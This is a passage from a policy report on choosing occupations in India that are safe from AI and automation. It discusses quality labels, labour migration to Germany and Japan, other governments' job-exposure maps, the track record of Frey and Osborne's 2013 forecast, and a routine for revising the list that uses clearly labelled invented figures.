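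Labels help when buyers would pay for quality but cannot recognise it. The economist Jie Bai tested this with watermelon sellers in a Chinese city. Some put stickers on their best fruit, and others used a laser to cut a label into the rind. The sellers with lasers supplied better fruit and earned more, while stickers, which anyone can copy, had much less effect. The improvement disappeared after the experiment ended. This suggests that the Handloom Mark has to be hard to fake and that the government has to keep paying for it.

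Searches found no comparable test of India's own export schemes, trade agreements or craft labels.

### Jobs abroad

A trade agreement can also let people work in another country. India's 2025 agreement with Britain allows up to 1,800 chefs, yoga instructors and classical musicians a year to work there temporarily. This fits Goyal's list, but even if cooks took every place, there would be only one for every 4,700 people in Indian food service.

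Germany could take far more people. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reported Goyal recalling the German foreign minister's figure of over 90,000 Indian workers a year. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already said in October 2024 that Germany would raise the number of visas for skilled Indians from 20,000 to 90,000 a year. German officials put the country's total need at 5 lakh skilled workers a year, according to IBEF, a trust that the commerce ministry set up to promote Indian business.

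Actual migration has been much slower. A German official quoted by New India Abroad said that 180,000 Indians worked in Germany in 2025, an increase of 656% in ten years. That implies about 24,000 ten years earlier and an average gain of roughly 15,600 a year. At that rate, Germany would take 1.25 lakh more Indians in eight years, equal to a twelfth of the 15 lakh technology workers in NITI Aayog's warning. At 90,000 a year, it would take 7.2 lakh, equal to almost half of them.

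The growth so far is hard to credit to official agreements. In 2022 the two countries signed a migration agreement with a target of sending at least 3,000 young professionals to Germany a year. *A Migration Miracle?* (Kipp, 2025) describes it as a set of non-binding declarations that speeds up visas but opens no new legal routes. In 2024 India complained that state programmes had missed the target. Germany replied that far more than 3,000 people had come by arranging the move themselves.

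The same official said that Indians in Germany earn more than the German median. Most of them are highly qualified, especially in science and technology, so their earnings are a poor guide to what a cook would earn. A fairer test comes from Bangladesh, where the government used a lottery to allocate visas for low-skilled work in Malaysia. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, Iffath Sharif and Maheshwor Shrestha compared winners with losers and found that migrants' earnings roughly tripled. Some applicants were promised a later place but never got one. They had spent time and money on skills that earned them nothing at home, and Indians who study German or Japanese for a job that falls through run the same risk.

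*India's Most Valuable Export* (The New York Times, 2025) describes Vanlal Peka, the 21-year-old son of a pig farmer in Mizoram, who was studying Japanese in a New Delhi basement and hoped to become a car mechanic in Japan. An earlier Japanese programme, which India joined in 2017, had taken just over 1,000 Indians by March 2024, according to Kipp.

Recruiters can take much of the gain from working abroad. Indian rules cap their fee at ₹30,000 plus tax, but many migrants pay up to $1,500 for a job in the Gulf and thousands of euros for one in Europe. India has just under 2,000 registered agencies and more than 3,000 unregistered ones. The official who protects emigrants has supervisory powers for only 18 countries, which do not include Germany. Even a well-arranged move may not last. In a survey cited in Outlook Business' *Germany Opens Gate for Indians, Offers Study Visas, More Jobs*, 2.6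 million immigrants had considered leaving Germany in the previous year, for reasons including discrimination and bureaucracy.

Unlike the other measures, migration lets cooks and hotel staff work for richer employers without waiting for Indian wages to rise. German recruiters already look for hospitality workers in India. But the external affairs, labour and skills ministries run migration policy, and recruitment does not have to follow Goyal's list. For example, the 2023 agreement with Italy now focuses on nurses, according to ThePrint.

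### How other governments have mapped jobs

In November 2023, Britain's Department for Education published an analysis that applied Felten's AI exposure scores to British occupations and identified which qualifications lead to exposed jobs. Management consultants ranked near the top for exposure, and roofers and plasterers near the bottom. The department published the ranking as information for people who plan training, without attaching a support scheme.

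In August 2025, Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, scored automation and assistance separately, then used an economic model to forecast employment up to 2050. It expected the largest losses among clerks and receptionists, and growth among cleaners and hospitality workers. This supports part of Goyal's list, but nobody can check a forecast for 2050 in time to help today's students.

Singapore's agencies study one sector at a time with employers. Their Jobs Transformation Maps show how much technology will change each role, what new skills it will need and which other roles its workers could move into. The government links the maps to retraining programmes in which it pays up to 90% of a worker's salary for a limited time, so the money goes mainly to people whose work is changing.

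None of the three governments promised that any occupation was safe. Singapore's approach is the most useful to India because it connects each rating to something a worker can do. India would find it hard to copy in full, because wage subsidies reach people through an employer and more than half of India's workers are self-employed.

### How the 2013 forecast turned out

The best-known ranking of threatened jobs is now old enough to test. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computer-controlled machines could take over each of 702 American occupations. They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels and nine characteristics of each job, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to score the whole list. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations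 that scored above 0.7, which they called high risk. They thought machines could take over these jobs "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not try to predict how many would actually disappear.

Their scores can be compared with the ILO's for jobs in Goyal's fields, but only by rank, because the two scales measure different things.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | ILO, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
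| Travel agents | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Chefs | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hotel cleaners | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Tour guides | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Waiters | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Hotel receptionists | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Travel agents were the safest of the seven in 2013 and are the most exposed now. Restaurant cooks went from the highest score to the second lowest. Some of the 2013 scores were odd even at the time. Tour guides scored 0.91, but a separate category of travel guides scored 0.057. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters as not automatable, yet their model gave waiters a 94% chance of automation, as American Action Forum pointed out.

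The ranking did not predict job losses well. Coelli and Borland (2019) called its predictions "anything but accurate" after six years. IndustryWeek reported that employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021. Recreational therapists had the lowest score, and their number fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job loss (0.26²).

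A newer test had slightly more favourable results. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 American occupations from 2019 to 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. But fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, distort the high-risk average. Without them, that group also lost about 6%. The sample is also unusual because it came from Microsoft's lists of the occupations with the most and least use for AI, and the pandemic affected many of these jobs.

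Broady and colleagues also grouped the occupations by Microsoft's scores. Employment rose by 4% in those with the most use for AI and fell by about 1% in those with the least. A government that had moved people into low-exposure work in 2019 would have put them in the group that did worse over the next five years. The figures end before AI agents came into wide use, so the more exposed group may not have kept its lead.

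Programming is the clearest case of a job that stopped looking safe. Frey and Osborne gave developers of computer applications a score of 0.042, and thought creative and social skills would protect most well-paid professions. By 2026, Broady and colleagues cited Anthropic's estimate that AI could automate nearly 75% of programming tasks, and Spotify's announcement that most of its developers now review code instead of writing it. The effect on employment came first among junior developers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that the number of American software developers aged 22–25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, with no similar fall among older developers.

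Craft artists scored 0.035 in 2013, almost the same as those developers, so a student relying on the ranking would have thought the two careers equally safe. The mistake about programming doesn't mean that craft will go the same way, since a language model can write code but cannot make pottery. But it is a reason to distrust any claim that creativity will protect a job, unless someone has tested what machines can do and what customers will pay for.

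### Whether to choose sectors at all

This record is part of the case against a list. If experts cannot tell which jobs will last, a government might do better to teach skills useful in many jobs and help people who lose work. Goyal and the labour minister have both urged people to keep upgrading their skills. Malik and Jain (2026), in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, also favour broad investment in skills, infrastructure and institutions. They worry less about AI replacing people in low-productivity sectors, where that risk is still limited, than about those sectors missing the productivity gains AI brings elsewhere.

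Another danger is that trade associations will lobby for a place on the list if it brings grants or cheap loans. Officials would find it hard to refuse, because a group can choose the evidence that favours it. Estimates of the number of craft workers, for example, differ by tens of lakhs. Small traders without an association, such as roadside cooks, could lose out to hotel chains that employ fewer people per rupee of sales.

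A list can also tie workers to low-paid trades, especially crafts that have stayed within a caste. A young weaver who gets a grant only if he keeps weaving has a reason to turn down better-paid work.

On the other hand, some policies have to name a trade. A tariff negotiator needs a list of goods, and a training college has to decide whether to buy ovens or looms. A government without an explicit list still makes these choices, but the public cannot see the reasons. Targeted training can also work well. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train low-paid workers for particular industries, and found that the best ones raised earnings by more than a tenth. The organisers had picked industries for their good pay and strong demand for workers, rather than for safety from AI.

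The best compromise is to use the list for policies that must name a trade, such as labels, tariffs and course places, and to give other help directly to people. A training grant that a weaver could spend on dyeing, bookkeeping or nursing would help her even if the ministry were wrong about handloom. Course places should also depend on pay and the number of vacancies as well as safety from AI.

### How to revise the list

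Frey and Osborne's ranking stayed in circulation for years while the technology changed. A list that officials revised only every five years could have missed chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. The ministry could avoid this with a fixed routine:

1. Publish the tasks, scores, prices and survey figures behind each entry, so that outsiders can check them. Until India has its own task survey, this would include the interviews with workers.
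2. Rescore the tasks every year with the newest AI, and recalculate the break-even point for robots and other machines.
3. Collect figures every year on hours, real hourly earnings, vacancies for beginners, and the share of employers that use AI or machines for the work.
4. Set two limits in advance, one that triggers an early review and one that removes the occupation.

Suppose that in 2027 the ministry lists cooks in independent restaurants. It decides to review the entry early if restaurants hire 20% fewer beginners or if the share of kitchens with cooking machines doubles. It will remove the entry if machines cut total hours or real hourly pay by more than 10%, the limit in the proposed definition. All the figures below are invented, and the first three data columns use 2027 as 100.

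| Year | Total hours | Real hourly pay | Beginners hired | Kitchens with cooking machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4% |
| 2029 | 99 | 101 | 76 | 11% |
| 2031 | 88 | 97 | 58 | 27% |

In 2029 hours and pay look healthy, but both warning limits have been passed, so the ministry rescores the occupation and tells training colleges to take fewer students. Officials could not have seen the problem from vacancies on job websites, because small restaurants often hire by word of mouth. They would need to ask the same few hundred owners each year how many beginners they had hired.

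By 2031 hours have fallen by 12%, which is over the limit. The ministry then has to check whether the fall is real. If each year's estimate has a standard error of 4%, the margin of error for the change is about 11 percentage points, so the true fall could be between 1% and 23%. Hours probably did fall, but a smaller survey could not have established this.

The next step is to check why the cooks' hours fell. If they fell by 19% in cities where many kitchens bought machines and by 4% in similar cities where few did, machines would be the likely cause, and the ministry would take the entry off the list. If hours fell by 12% in both groups, a recession would be more likely, and the ministry could keep the entry while helping the cooks in other ways.

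When an occupation is removed from the list, the ministry should stop recruiting trainees for it but keep helping people already in the trade. Otherwise cooks would lose support just as machines were taking their work, and their employers would have good reason to dispute the figures. The ministry could let current students finish and offer working cooks a grant to retrain. It should also rescore occupations that are not on the list, since some will turn out to be safer than they looked, as insurance underwriting did after 2013.
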